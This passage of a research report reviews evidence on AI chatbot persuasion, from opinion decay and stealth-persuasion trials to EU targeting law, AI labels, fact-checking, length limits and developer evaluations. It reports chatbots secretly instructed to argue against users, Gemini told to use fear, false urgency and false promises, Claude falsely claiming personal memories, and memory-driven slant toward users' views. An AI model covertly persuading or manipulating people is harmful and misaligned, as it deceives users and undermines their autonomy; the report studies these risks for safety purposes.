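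The longest follow-up came five to ten months after the experiments with human experts, when 2,782 participants rated their policy positions again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp (interval 0.4 to 3.3), about 14% of its original size, while the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, which was indistinguishable from zero.

Together, these results suggest that opinions slip back quickly at first and more slowly later. If 40% of the effect survived each month, only about 1% would be left after five months:

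0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01

The two follow-ups used different models and issues, and the interval for the later one runs from 3% to 26% of the original effect. But even 3% is more than would remain if the effect faded at a constant rate.

The later follow-up also gives weak evidence that people weighed the AI's many claims. Opinion changes usually fade faster when people make them without much thought than when they think carefully. If the AI had persuaded people only by the length of its list, its effect should have faded faster than the humans' effect. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues saw no sign of this, but the human effect was by then too close to zero for a precise comparison.

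How much fading matters depends on the persuader's purpose. A charity keeps a donation even if the donor later loses interest. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, participants received another £1 bonus, and neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave, but the first gifts had already been made. Similarly, a fraudster needs to persuade someone only until the transfer goes through. An election campaign can deal with fading by talking to people in the last week, but someone who wants to change a country's view of immigration for good would have to keep persuading people.

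### When people choose what to talk about

Paying participants makes persuasion look more effective than it would be outside a study. Payment ensures that people see the message and keeps them reading long replies full of facts, and the sample leaves out everyone who would never volunteer. Participants in the UK experiment typically talked for longer than they had to, but they had already set the time aside.

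Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion under conditions closer to ordinary use. They recruited registered voters from three US states to use a chatbot they had built with web search, voice and other common features. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for another eight weeks. One group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the person's view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about UBI at the end.

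Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (interval 0 to 0.069), or about 1 point on a 0 to 100 scale. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 12 points, roughly ten times as much. The conversation's effect is similar to the results of other experiments with paid volunteers, so these voters were not unusually hard to persuade.

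Part of the difference came from a lack of opportunities. The researchers had expected almost everyone in the hidden-persuasion group to see UBI mentioned, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the daily news summary and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 40% of the group still had not seen UBI mentioned.

The hidden instructions raised the share of people who met at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 pp. Dividing the overall effect by that share estimates the effect on the people who met one:

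0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07

That is still about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Rarity therefore explains a factor of about two, and other causes must explain the remaining factor of about five. Some of the remaining gap may be due to fading, since the estimated effect was about twice as large among people who had an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the final survey. Brevity is another likely cause, since the chatbot wrote a median of 54 words about UBI per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. A passing remark leaves little room for facts, which fits the evidence that persuasion depends on how much a chatbot can say.

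People who used the modified chatbot were also slightly more likely to say that it was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company whose chatbot argued more forcefully might persuade more people, but it would also be easier to catch.

Some features of this experiment favoured persuasion. Few Americans have fixed opinions on UBI, and participants were paid for at least ten conversations a week. Other features worked against it, since the instructions were deliberately restrained and participants knew they were in a study. The result is good evidence about a company that quietly adjusts a general assistant, but weaker evidence about a scammer or a chatbot that someone relies on for companionship.

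### The search for persuasion in the 2026 midterms

Outside experiments, the clearest attempts to use conversational AI for persuasion come from election campaigns. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported that a growing number of US campaigns were using chatbots to text voters before the November 2026 midterm elections. The campaigns gave the chatbots approved material, recorded what voters cared about and sometimes tried to change their minds. A person usually writes the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies (Javaid, 2026, *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*).

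Most voters don't reply to campaign texts. Marty Santalucia, a partner at a company that provides such texting, told Javaid that about 5 to 10% of people respond, and that 10 to 20% of those who respond exchange ten or more texts. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) cited a campaign in which only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10 to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more.

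To estimate roughly how much these rates reduce a strong effect, suppose that everyone who stays in the conversation moves by 13.9 pp, the average for leading models in the contests with human experts, and that nobody else moves. The average effect across all the voters contacted is then 13.9 pp multiplied by the share who stay.

| Source of the rates | Share who reply | Share of those who stay | Share of all voters who stay | Average effect on all voters contacted |
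|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign cited by Tadepalli | 1.7% | 10 to 20% | 0.17 to 0.34% | 0.02 to 0.05 pp |
| Santalucia's figures | 5 to 10% | 10 to 20% | 0.5 to 2% | 0.07 to 0.28 pp |

The assumptions are crude because the two sources define staying differently, some people may change their minds after a few texts, and voters who chat with a campaign at length may already support it. But no plausible adjustment brings the average close to 13.9 pp.

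Tadepalli argues that AI persuasion has had no visible effect in the real world. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the midterms. Republicans did about 90% of this spending and lost badly. Polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races, but if late persuasion by Republicans had worked, polls should have overestimated them. Foreign influence operations have been no more successful. In OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models, none of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads.

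This evidence rules out a very large effect, but not a small one. There was no control group, so nobody knows how Republicans would have done without AI. Polls can also be wrong for many reasons, and a shift of 0.3 pp is too small to detect when the error is four points. Most of the money went on advertisements, which viewers can't argue with, rather than on the long conversations that work best in experiments. OpenAI can report only the influence operations it discovers, which may be the clumsier ones.

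Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, suggests that the effect is missing because getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them once they are listening. This is consistent with an estimate Simon cites, that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The saving is only about a quarter to a half, even though generating the text costs almost nothing, because a campaign still has to pay to reach people.

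Velez and colleagues, whose results support this argument, also say that an effect as small as the one they found could still matter in a close election. Another reply is that getting people's attention is not an obstacle when they start the conversation themselves. In the last week of September 2026, about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and almost 6% touched on politics or social issues more broadly. These are small shares of a very large number of conversations.

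Linch also thinks AI's advantage over professionals probably doesn't extend to the real world yet, but defines persuasion more broadly, to include capturing attention and building relationships. An AI that became good at both would overcome the obstacle Simon describes, but experiments that guarantee participants' attention would not reveal this improvement.

### Choosing the audience

If reach limits persuasion, personal data could still help, most simply by showing a campaign whom to contact, even if it made no message more convincing. In the UK experiment, conversations moved opinion by 9.4 pp on average but by 15.2 pp among people who initially disagreed with the position. A campaign that knew who disagreed could send a generic chatbot only to them and gain an additional 5.8 pp per conversation, more than 13 times the 0.43 pp gained by giving the model personal data.

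That comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of selecting an audience, because people who disagree may be the least willing to talk outside a paid study. But a group that wants signatures should contact people who already agree, since signing rose mainly among existing supporters.

For example, suppose a group can hold 1,000 conversations, 40% of the public already supports its cause, and a conversation raises signing by 30 percentage points among supporters and 5 among everyone else. Contacting people at random brings in 400 × 0.30 + 600 × 0.05 = 150 extra signatures. Using data to contact only supporters brings in 1,000 × 0.30 = 300, twice as many with the same argument. Rules on data could therefore matter even if tailoring the argument adds little.

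Campaigns already use data in ways that don't involve tailoring. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) described a service that simulates groups of voters that Republican campaigns can poll and use to test advertisements. If the simulations are accurate, they could help a campaign find the best generic message. The texting chatbots that Javaid described record what each voter wants, and campaigns use the answers to shape later messages.

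Data may also help a persuader find the right moment or keep someone talking. Velez and colleagues replayed participants' earlier conversations to predict how often UBI would come up naturally. The third of participants with the most predicted openings went on to have an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest. Old chats can therefore be used to predict who will be easy to reach, but the first group's opinions moved no more than the second's.

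It is less clear whether personal data hold attention. Many participants had imported a summary of their preferences from another AI, and trust in the new chatbot rose a little during the first four weeks. But all participants had the same features, so the experiment could not separate the effect of personalization from that of habit.

### What ChatGPT remembers about a voter

A chatbot's memory can also change what people read when nobody is trying to persuade them. ChatGPT uses earlier conversations to tailor its answers, even if the user never asked it to remember anything. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), researchers at Princeton University tested how this affects the political information ChatGPT gives.

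Between October 31 and November 3, 2026, just before the midterms, researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent the same questions through each person's own account, twice with memory on and twice with memory off. Some questions were about the candidates' positions or how tariffs had affected the country, and others were requests for voting advice. Two AI models then rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without being told which answers had used memory.

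The repetition was essential because ChatGPT's answers vary even under the same setting, so a difference between an answer with memory and one without it could be chance. The researchers therefore compared this difference with the usual difference between two answers under the same setting. Memory increased the difference in slant by 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale.

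With memory on, answers also moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own side, so Democrats got slightly more Democratic answers and Republicans slightly more Republican ones. Some answers changed much more. When one Democrat asked about Michigan's Senate race, the answer was rated 0 with memory off but −3 with memory on, when ChatGPT recommended the Democratic candidate. Only 2 of 576 answers to questions about voting made such a recommendation, both with memory on. More often, the change was in what the answers emphasized, with no substantial difference in sources or tone.

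These results are preliminary. The 0.10 measures how far the AI's answers moved, so it can't be compared with the 0.034 from the UBI experiment, which measures how far people's opinions moved. In most persuasion experiments, the AI argues against a person's view. Here its answers lean towards what the person already thinks, which is more likely to strengthen a belief than to reverse it. If the slant is about equal for both parties, it would do little to change who wins an election, but it could leave the parties' supporters with different impressions of the same candidates.

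The effect could still reach many people. In surveys the researchers cite, 8% to 40% of US adults said they had used AI for election information, depending on how the question was worded. These people ask for the information and want to read the answer, so they don't ignore it the way people ignore campaign texts. To find out whether the slant changes minds, researchers could randomly assign people to have memory on or off for several weeks before an election, then measure their opinions of the candidates.

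## Limits on personal data, AI labels and warnings

Rules against microtargeting limit what persuaders may know about people, while labels and warnings identify who or what is trying to persuade them. Neither changes the argument, so if generic arguments account for most of AI's persuasive effect, both may prevent less persuasion than their supporters hope.

### What EU law restricts

The main European law on political targeting is *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). According to the European Commission, it has applied in full since October 10, 2025.

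One part of the Regulation requires transparency from anyone who sells political advertising services, online or offline. Publishers must label each political advertisement, name its sponsor and disclose any targeting. The other part restricts targeting and applies only online. A campaign may use personal data to target people only under three conditions:

- Whoever controls the data must have collected them from the person, which rules out buying them from a data broker.
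- The person must have explicitly agreed to their use for political advertising, separately from any other consent.
- The targeting must not involve profiling based on sensitive data, such as political opinions, religion, race or health. Consent does not lift this ban.

Sensitive data also includes inferences, even wrong ones, such as a campaign's guess at someone's religion from the web pages they visit. Campaigns also may not target anyone they know to be at least a year below voting age. Parties can still send newsletters to members and subscribers, as long as they don't use personal data to choose who gets which message.

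The Regulation does not restrict the content of advertisements. A campaign that sends the same long list of factual claims to every voter needs no personal data, so the targeting rules don't affect it.

The law defines targeting as using personal data to address an advertisement only to particular people, or to exclude them. This covers choosing an audience, and data may help a campaign more with that than with wording. It probably also covers tailored wording, because a message written for one voter is an advertisement that only that voter receives.

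### Whether a chatbot conversation counts

Neither the Regulation's definitions nor its targeting rules mention chatbots, so whether they cover a chatbot depends on who runs it and why. Political advertising includes delivering a message "by any means" for a party or candidate, as well as messages from anyone else that are "liable and designed" to influence an election, a vote or a law. The service is usually paid for, but the targeting rules also cover in-house work. The European Commission's draft *Guidance to support the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2025) gives the example of political actors who do their own targeting.

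The table applies these definitions to four cases. It is an interpretation of the text, not settled law.

| Chatbot | Labelling rules | Targeting rules, if it uses personal data |
|---|---|---|
| A company runs it for a party, for payment | Probably apply | Probably apply |
| A party builds and runs its own | Probably don't apply | Probably apply |
| An AI company secretly instructs its general chatbot to favour a candidate | Probably don't apply unless someone pays for it | Arguably apply |
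| A general chatbot answers a voter's question with no such instruction | Probably don't apply | Probably don't apply |

The last case would include the slight slant that memory gives ChatGPT's answers about elections. According to the Regulation's preamble, the intention to influence must be evident from the circumstances, and a message's effect alone does not establish it.

What a voter types is harder to classify. Someone who tells a party's chatbot "I've always been a socialist" has given it data about their political opinions. If adapting to that remark counts as profiling, it is banned even with the voter's consent, and the chatbot could hardly discuss politics. If it counts as merely answering, the chatbot can collect during the conversation much of the information that the law denied it beforehand. The Regulation also doesn't define "online", so it is unclear whether the rules cover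 a chatbot that sends ordinary text messages.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, has to write guidelines on these rules. It was still drafting them in June, when it published the *Report on stakeholder event on processing of personal data* (2026). Participants at the March event told the board that they found it hard to distinguish permissible personalization from prohibited profiling. The European Commission had published its *Guidelines to support the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2025) in October 2025, but the draft version left the targeting rules to the EDPB.

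Legal clarity was also on the agenda of the European Commission's *Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation*, a meeting on November 4, 2026. Six days later, the Commission began consulting on separate election guidelines that focus on generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU push targets AI-fuelled threats to election integrity* (2026). The guidelines apply only to very large platforms and search engines.

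### What a perfect data ban would leave

Suppose a ban works perfectly and no persuader ever sees personal data before a conversation. In the UK experiment, personal data added 0.43 pp to an effect of about 9 pp. The share of the effect that remains under the ban is then:

9 ÷ (9 + 0.43) ≈ 0.95

The ban on using personal data removes about 5% of the effect of each conversation. Personal data added 0.43 pp, with a confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.64 pp, so between 93% and 98% of the effect would remain. Even if personal data added 1 pp, more than any method in that experiment achieved, 90% would remain. If the gain were still 0.43 pp for the leading models tested by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, which moved opinion by 13.9 pp, 97% would remain. Personal data would have to add about 9 pp, roughly 21 times the measured gain, for a ban to halve the effect of a conversation.

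This estimate applies to policy opinions measured immediately after a conversation. It assumes that years of private chats would help a persuader no more than the experiment's survey answers did, which nobody has tested. It also assumes that the chatbot is still allowed to respond to what people type. A ban could remove more of the persuasive effect of short messages. In the one donation experiment where tailoring helped, generic posts raised 81% as much money as tailored ones.

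The most doubtful assumption is that the ban does not change whom campaigns reach. In the UK experiment, conversations shifted the views of people who initially disagreed by about 15 percentage points. If a campaign had used personal data to find those people, and a ban forced it to contact voters at random, the average effect would fall from about 15 points to 9, or 60% of its original size, mostly because the campaign would be reaching different people.

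In practice, a rule can also change how many people a campaign reaches. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), Meta blamed the Regulation's "unworkable requirements" for its decision to stop carrying such advertisements from October 6, 2025. Google also left the market, according to *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* (2026) by Who Targets Me, a group that monitors online political advertising. Generic advertisements disappeared from these platforms along with targeted ones, although the law permits both. Participants at the EDPB event reported that many platforms and publishers had cut back on political advertising or stopped carrying it. Several said the easiest way to comply with the targeting rules was to avoid any activity the rules cover.

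Who Targets Me argues that this hurt centrist parties and probably helped the far-right AfD in the September 2026 election in the German state of Saxony-Anhalt. Before the 2025 federal election, the AfD accounted for only 2.75% of political advertising spending on the major platforms, while the Greens spent about ten times as much. These figures show which parties used the ads they later lost, but not how many votes the ads won. Experiments on US campaign advertisements found very small effects, so the loss may have mattered little.

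### Reasons that do not depend on persuasion

A data ban can be worth having even if it leaves 95% of the persuasive effect, partly because it protects privacy. Using someone's political views without permission is an intrusion even if the advertisement fails to persuade them. Carrella and colleagues note that people rarely consent to microtargeting, and that companies can infer traits many people want to keep private, such as sexual orientation. In Berlin, decisions dated September 24, 2026 found that the CDU, SPD, Greens and Left had broken EU data protection law in 2021 by aiming Facebook advertisements at voters' political interests (Rijo, *Berlin finds CDU, SPD, Greens and Left broke GDPR with Facebook targeting*, 2026).

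Targeting also lets a party make contradictory promises. It could promise drivers a cut in fuel tax and environmentalists an increase. At least one promise must be false, but neither group sees what the other was told. A data ban makes this harder but does not prevent it, because a chatbot can ask voters what they want before making a promise.

Another reason to limit the use of personal data is to protect people at vulnerable moments. Simchon and colleagues cite a report that Facebook had technology to identify teenagers who felt "worthless" or "insecure", though apparently it never offered this to advertisers. Such uses could be harmful even if personal data adds little to persuasion on average. An average gain of 0.43 pp could mean that the data moved 2% of people by 21.5 points and had no effect on anyone else. The UK experiment did not look for such a group, and a survey about public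 policy would be unlikely to reveal one. However, the Regulation covers only political advertising, so it wouldn't help the nurse whose employer's chatbot has information about the divorce and the burnout.

Finally, targeting makes campaigns harder to scrutinize, because journalists and opponents cannot answer a message that only its recipient sees. Carrella and colleagues mention the allegation that Donald Trump's 2016 campaign showed African-American voters reminders of Hillary Clinton's past remarks to discourage them from voting. The Regulation provides for a public archive of online political advertisements, which would make such tactics easier to detect. But limits on personal data do not make a chatbot's arguments public, because it has a different private conversation with each voter even without such data.

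These reasons have to be weighed against the benefits of targeting. The European Union acknowledges in the Regulation that targeting can help inform citizens, and a candidate for a town council has good reason to advertise only in that town. Participants at the EDPB event disagreed about whether a campaign may use IP addresses to estimate where people live.

### Warning people about targeting

If some targeting remains legal, a warning might make people more wary of it. Simchon and colleagues proposed software that compares an advertisement with the reader's personality and alerts them when the two match suspiciously well. Carrella and colleagues tested such a warning in three studies.

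All participants had scored in the top or bottom 30% for openness to experience. Each person rated the persuasiveness of 15 political advertisements that had run on Facebook, shown without pictures. Ten of the advertisements matched the person's level of openness and five did not. A pop-up covered five of the matching advertisements, chosen at random, until the participant closed it. In the later studies, the pop-up described the advertisement as "written in a style tailored to appeal to you".

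The table gives results in points on a five-point scale. The last column shows the loss from the warning divided by the advantage of matching.

| Study | Participants | Advantage of matched advertisements | Loss from the warning (95% interval) | Share of advantage removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 666 | 0.215 | 0.026 (−0.044 to 0.097) | 12% |
| 2a | 432 | 0.149 | 0.033 (−0.039 to 0.106) | 22% |
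| 2b | 669 | 0.171 | 0.063 (0.001 to 0.126) | 37% |

Matched advertisements kept most of their estimated advantage in every study, and the loss from the warning was statistically significant only in the last one. Carrella and colleagues concluded that even this loss was too small to matter, because they treated any change of less than 0.126 points as practically zero. But 0.126 points is between 59% and 85% of the advantage of matching. By that standard, a warning could remove more than half of the advantage and still count as having practically no effect. The studies therefore show that warnings don't eliminate the benefit of targeting, but they don't show that warnings have no effect.

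The experiment may also have understated how well the warnings would work elsewhere. Participants knew that some targeted advertisements would have no pop-up, so they may have been suspicious of all of them. They also knew that the targeting relied on their own answers to earlier surveys, whereas Simchon and colleagues cite research in which advertisements became less effective when people learned that the advertiser had used their data in ways they considered unacceptable, such as inferring traits without consent. Some participants may instead have read the pop-up as a recommendation. These results concern how persuasive people found the advertisements, not whether the advertisements changed their minds.

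Even a perfect warning would only reduce a targeted message's persuasive effect to that of an untargeted one. In conversations about policy, that would again leave about 95% of the effect.

### Labelling messages as AI-generated

A label that identifies AI as the author could in principle weaken generic arguments too. The EU's AI Act includes a labelling requirement, and two US bills from 2023 proposed similar rules. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports a July 2024 experiment with 1,601 Americans that tested whether labels reduce persuasion.

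GPT-4o wrote a message supporting each of four policies, on climate geoengineering, drug imports, pay for college athletes and the liability of social media platforms. The researchers corrected factual errors and showed each participant one message. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

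Support rose by an average of 9.74 points. The study had no control group, but comparing the labels doesn't require one. Support after reading was 0.11 points higher with the AI label than with no label (interval −1.73 to 1.96) and 1.04 points lower with the AI label than with the human label (interval −2.89 to 0.80). Neither difference was statistically significant. The labels also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or how willing they were to share it.

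The comparison between the AI label and no label matters most for policy, because human-written messages would normally carry no label. The interval for this comparison makes it unlikely that the AI label reduced the average shift by more than 1.73 points, or about 18%. Of the participants who saw the label, 94.6% believed it. But 31% of people who saw no label also thought AI had written the message, so the label changed the beliefs of only about two thirds of readers. Its effect on people who would not otherwise have suspected AI authorship could be somewhat larger than the average.

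Other studies have found that labels do lower people's opinion of a message. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which people judged the same arguments less persuasive with an AI label than with a human one, and another study in which people disliked vaccine messages written by GPT-3 when they knew the source. These findings may be compatible with the null result, because they concern what people thought of the messages, whereas Gallegos and colleagues measured changes in opinion.

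### Why knowing the source may not help

Gallegos and colleagues suggest one explanation, which is that factual, logical arguments are credible regardless of their source. For example, if a medicine costs half as much in Canada as in the United States, that is a reason to allow imports no matter who wrote the message. The researchers had told GPT-4o to use evidence and expert endorsement in its messages.

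This explanation is incomplete, because most readers can't check the price of the medicine and have to rely on the author. The label should therefore matter if readers trust AI less than the author they would imagine without it. Readers in this experiment apparently didn't trust AI less, perhaps because the label described the model as an expert. A plain "AI-generated" label, or one that included how often models make false claims, might have had more effect.

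Labels should work better against arguments that depend on who is speaking. "As a nurse, I have seen patients go without this medicine" loses its force once the reader knows that no nurse wrote it. The same is true of Claude's claim in the quiz experiment to remember Darwin's ship from a history of science class. Gallegos and colleagues expect labels to have a larger effect on such human-sounding appeals. If so, labels are least useful against the long factual arguments that have changed policy opinions the most.

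An AI label also leaves out the persuader's motive. Someone who knows that AI wrote a message about drug imports still doesn't know whether a patients' group or a drug company paid for it. The EU's political advertising labels must name the sponsor. Knowing the sponsor might make readers look harder at the evidence, but neither of these experiments tested the effect of naming one.

A label could also reduce persuasion by discouraging people from replying. Few voters reply to campaign texts, and some might ignore one if they knew a chatbot had sent it. If a label halved the number of replies, it would prevent about half of the persuasion, even if the arguments were just as persuasive to those who replied. Neither experiment could detect this effect, because both paid people to read every message.

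## Safeguards aimed at the argument and the model

Data rules and labels leave the argument unchanged, but other safeguards restrict what a chatbot may say or which positions a model will argue for. These safeguards more directly target the argument, which produces most of the persuasive effect. They also affect ordinary answers, because a chatbot that explains a pension reform uses many of the same facts as one that campaigns for it.

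### Requiring accurate claims

A developer can train or instruct a model to make only claims it can support. The developer can also have a second model check each claim against the web before the chatbot replies, and delete or correct any that fail.

Simply instructing a model to be accurate can achieve a lot. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories but remained about as good at refuting them. The instruction favoured refutation because nearly all the good evidence was against the conspiracy theories. It would probably favour neither side as strongly in a dispute over the pension age, where both sides have plenty of true facts to choose from.

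The UK experiment allows a rough estimate of what a perfect checker would achieve in such a dispute. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt, training and personal data, chatbots made about 22 claims per conversation, of which 29.7%, or between six and seven, were inaccurate. Deleting those would reduce the total persuasive effect of 15.9 pp by about 2.0 pp if each claim adds 0.30 pp, or by about 1.3 pp if each doubling of the number of claims adds 2.6 pp. Around nine tenths of the effect would remain, and perhaps more if the chatbot replaced the deleted claims with true ones.

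Checking every claim takes time and money, and checkers make mistakes. Hackenburg and colleagues used automated ratings that agreed well, but not perfectly, with those of professional fact-checkers. A strict checker would also delete some true claims about recent events because it could not yet find support for them.

The most likely failure is that a chatbot states true facts but leaves out others that matter. A chatbot that favours a higher pension age could point out that people live longer than they did in 1950 and omit that poorer people die younger. The claim would pass the check. To detect the omission, the checker would have to compare the whole conversation with some standard of a fair account, and people disagree far more about what counts as fair than about whether a figure is correct.

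Even an imperfect check is useful, because listeners rarely notice false claims themselves. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues argue that accuracy will therefore depend more on the people who build and deploy AI than on its audience. In their experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others far less, so choosing a more accurate model would help.

### Limiting length and speed

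A limit on the length and speed of an AI's replies reduces the number of claims it makes without requiring anyone to judge them. In the contest with human experts, such a limit reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 percentage points. Conversations averaged 6.4 turns with the limit and 6.5 without it, so participants did not make up for the shorter replies by taking more turns.

The limited AI kept about 70% of its persuasive effect, and a general limit would make chatbots worse at other tasks. For example, someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together needs a complete answer quickly, and a voter who wants to compare five manifestos can't learn much from 55 words every minute and a half.

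A length limit is also hard to enforce. Models don't reliably keep to a length set in a prompt, so a company would need software that rejects long replies. Even then, a persuader could send more messages or come back the next day, which the experiment prevented by allowing at most ten turns. A length limit could also make tailoring more useful to persuaders if personal data help most when space is short, as some of the debate and donation results suggest.

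### Showing the opposing case

If a large number of one-sided claims persuades people, giving the other side similar space should cancel part of the effect. A chatbot could present the best arguments against its position, or a second chatbot could reply to the first. OpenAI already aims for something similar in ordinary use. According to its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), it designs ChatGPT to be objective by default and not to nudge users in a particular direction by hiding relevant facts or viewpoints.

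The evidence from persuasion experiments is indirect. After the conspiracy dialogues, a second chatbot's rebuttal more than reversed the effect of the first, but it corrected falsehoods rather than giving both sides of a policy dispute. Chen and colleagues analyzed conversations and found that acknowledging uncertainty and trade-offs was associated with less opinion change. For each extra point on their five-point rating of this strategy, opinions moved 0.117 points less on the opinion scale. This evidence is weak because the human and AI raters agreed less about this strategy than about most others, and the researchers did not assign it at random.

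A chatbot that gives both sides of a policy question equal space might still move average opinion in one direction. In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 increased the share of people on its side by 26.2 percentage points when it argued for a policy and by 11.8 when it argued against one. The other three models showed the same pattern. The arguments in favour went to opponents of the policy and the arguments against went to supporters, so the difference may come from the people rather than the arguments, but average opinion could shift in either case.

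A balance requirement can also spread falsehoods. A chatbot that had to present the best case that aircraft trails contain mind-control chemicals would be spreading a theory the person may never have heard of. Someone therefore has to decide which questions should get two sides. A persuader could also follow the rule in form only by choosing a weak objection and answering it convincingly.

### Matching wording to the evidence

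A model's wording is calibrated if it sounds as certain as the answer is likely to be right. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) developed a way to rewrite answers to meet this standard in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*. Language models first estimate how confident an answer would sound to readers, and the software corrects this estimate using test questions with known answers. It then looks up hedging phrases that convey the corrected level of confidence, and another model uses them to rewrite the answer.

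In its simplest form, the correction multiplies the odds by a constant. Suppose answers that sound 90% certain are right only 60% of the time. Their odds should be 1.5 instead of 9, so the software divides all odds by six. For an answer that sounds 80% certain, the odds fall from 4 to 0.67, a probability of 40%. The full method can also stretch or compress the range of confidence.

The method improved the match between expressed confidence and accuracy by up to 58% across three sets of questions and five open models. Yeh and colleagues did not test whether it changed how persuasive the answers were. The experiment by Wu and colleagues suggests it could, since hedged messages moved beliefs about a third less than neutral ones. But calibration would add hedges only to doubtful claims, so a chatbot that used well-established facts would lose little of its persuasive effect.

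The method also depends on questions that have correct answers. It could make a chatbot suitably cautious about how many workers will support each pensioner in 2050, but it can't determine how confident the chatbot should sound when it says that Britain ought to raise the pension age.

### How to test a model

Developers need to measure how persuasive a model is to decide which safeguards it needs, and the result can depend heavily on the prompt. In the November 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5 was the most persuasive of four models with the plain prompt and the least persuasive with the information prompt. A tester who used only the information prompt, which was the most persuasive one in the UK experiment, would have judged GPT-5 the safest of the four, even though it was as persuasive as Claude Sonnet 4.5 when each model's best result was compared.

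A determined persuader will look for the prompt that works best with a particular model, so testers should do the same. They should try several strong generic prompts and a version of each that adds personal data. The highest of several results is likely to be partly luck, so they should then retest the best prompt with new participants.

Measuring only opinions can mislead too. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, the prompt that told the model to use facts was the best at changing opinions but the weakest at getting signatures. A model may therefore need different prompts for opinions and actions. Testers should also report accuracy alongside persuasiveness, because a change that makes a model more persuasive may make it less truthful.

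It is also useful to compare chatbots with the persuasion that campaigns already use. Chen and colleagues showed some participants a campaign-style video on immigration, which increased the share of people on its side by 13.5 percentage points. The chatbots averaged 20.3 points on the same issue. The 6.8-point difference is a better measure of what AI adds than a comparison with a control group that saw no argument.

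Google DeepMind tests for manipulation as well as persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, using Gemini 3 Pro. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. One group read one-sided information on cards. The second and third groups talked to a model with a hidden goal. The model was told not to deceive the second group, and to use manipulative tactics on the third, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and false promises.

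In the policy conversations, the model used at least one of eight such tactics in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate, compared with 8.8% otherwise. But the two versions did not differ significantly in their effect on opinions or actions, and both beat the cards on three of the four measures. If Google DeepMind had only counted tactics, the version not told to manipulate would have looked more than three times as safe, even though it persuaded people about as well. This supports the view that most of the persuasion in policy conversations comes from ordinary argument.

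Manipulative tactics may matter more in other areas. Instructions to manipulate made the model better at strengthening people's existing investment preferences and at reversing their preferences between supplements. Results in India also mostly differed from the UK and the US, so test results from one country or subject may not apply to others.

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) found a similar problem in 13,590 scenarios, ranging from negotiations to automated office work. The study ranked six models by how often they manipulated in each of six settings, then calculated how closely the rankings matched, with 1 meaning identical and 0 meaning unrelated. The average was 0.055, so a model's ranking in one setting was almost useless for predicting its ranking in another. These results measure how often models try to manipulate, not whether they succeed.

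### What developers do now

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe dangers, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, and graded each risk from low to critical. It removed persuasion in April 2025. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that the framework would prioritize risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

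*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI argued that many persuasion risks need solutions from society as a whole, but Zvi Mowshowitz found this unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. The evidence on reach partly supports OpenAI, because a persuasive model does little harm until it reaches an audience. But a company that already has a large audience, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, has more reason than most to measure persuasion before release.

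The Preparedness Framework may change again. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

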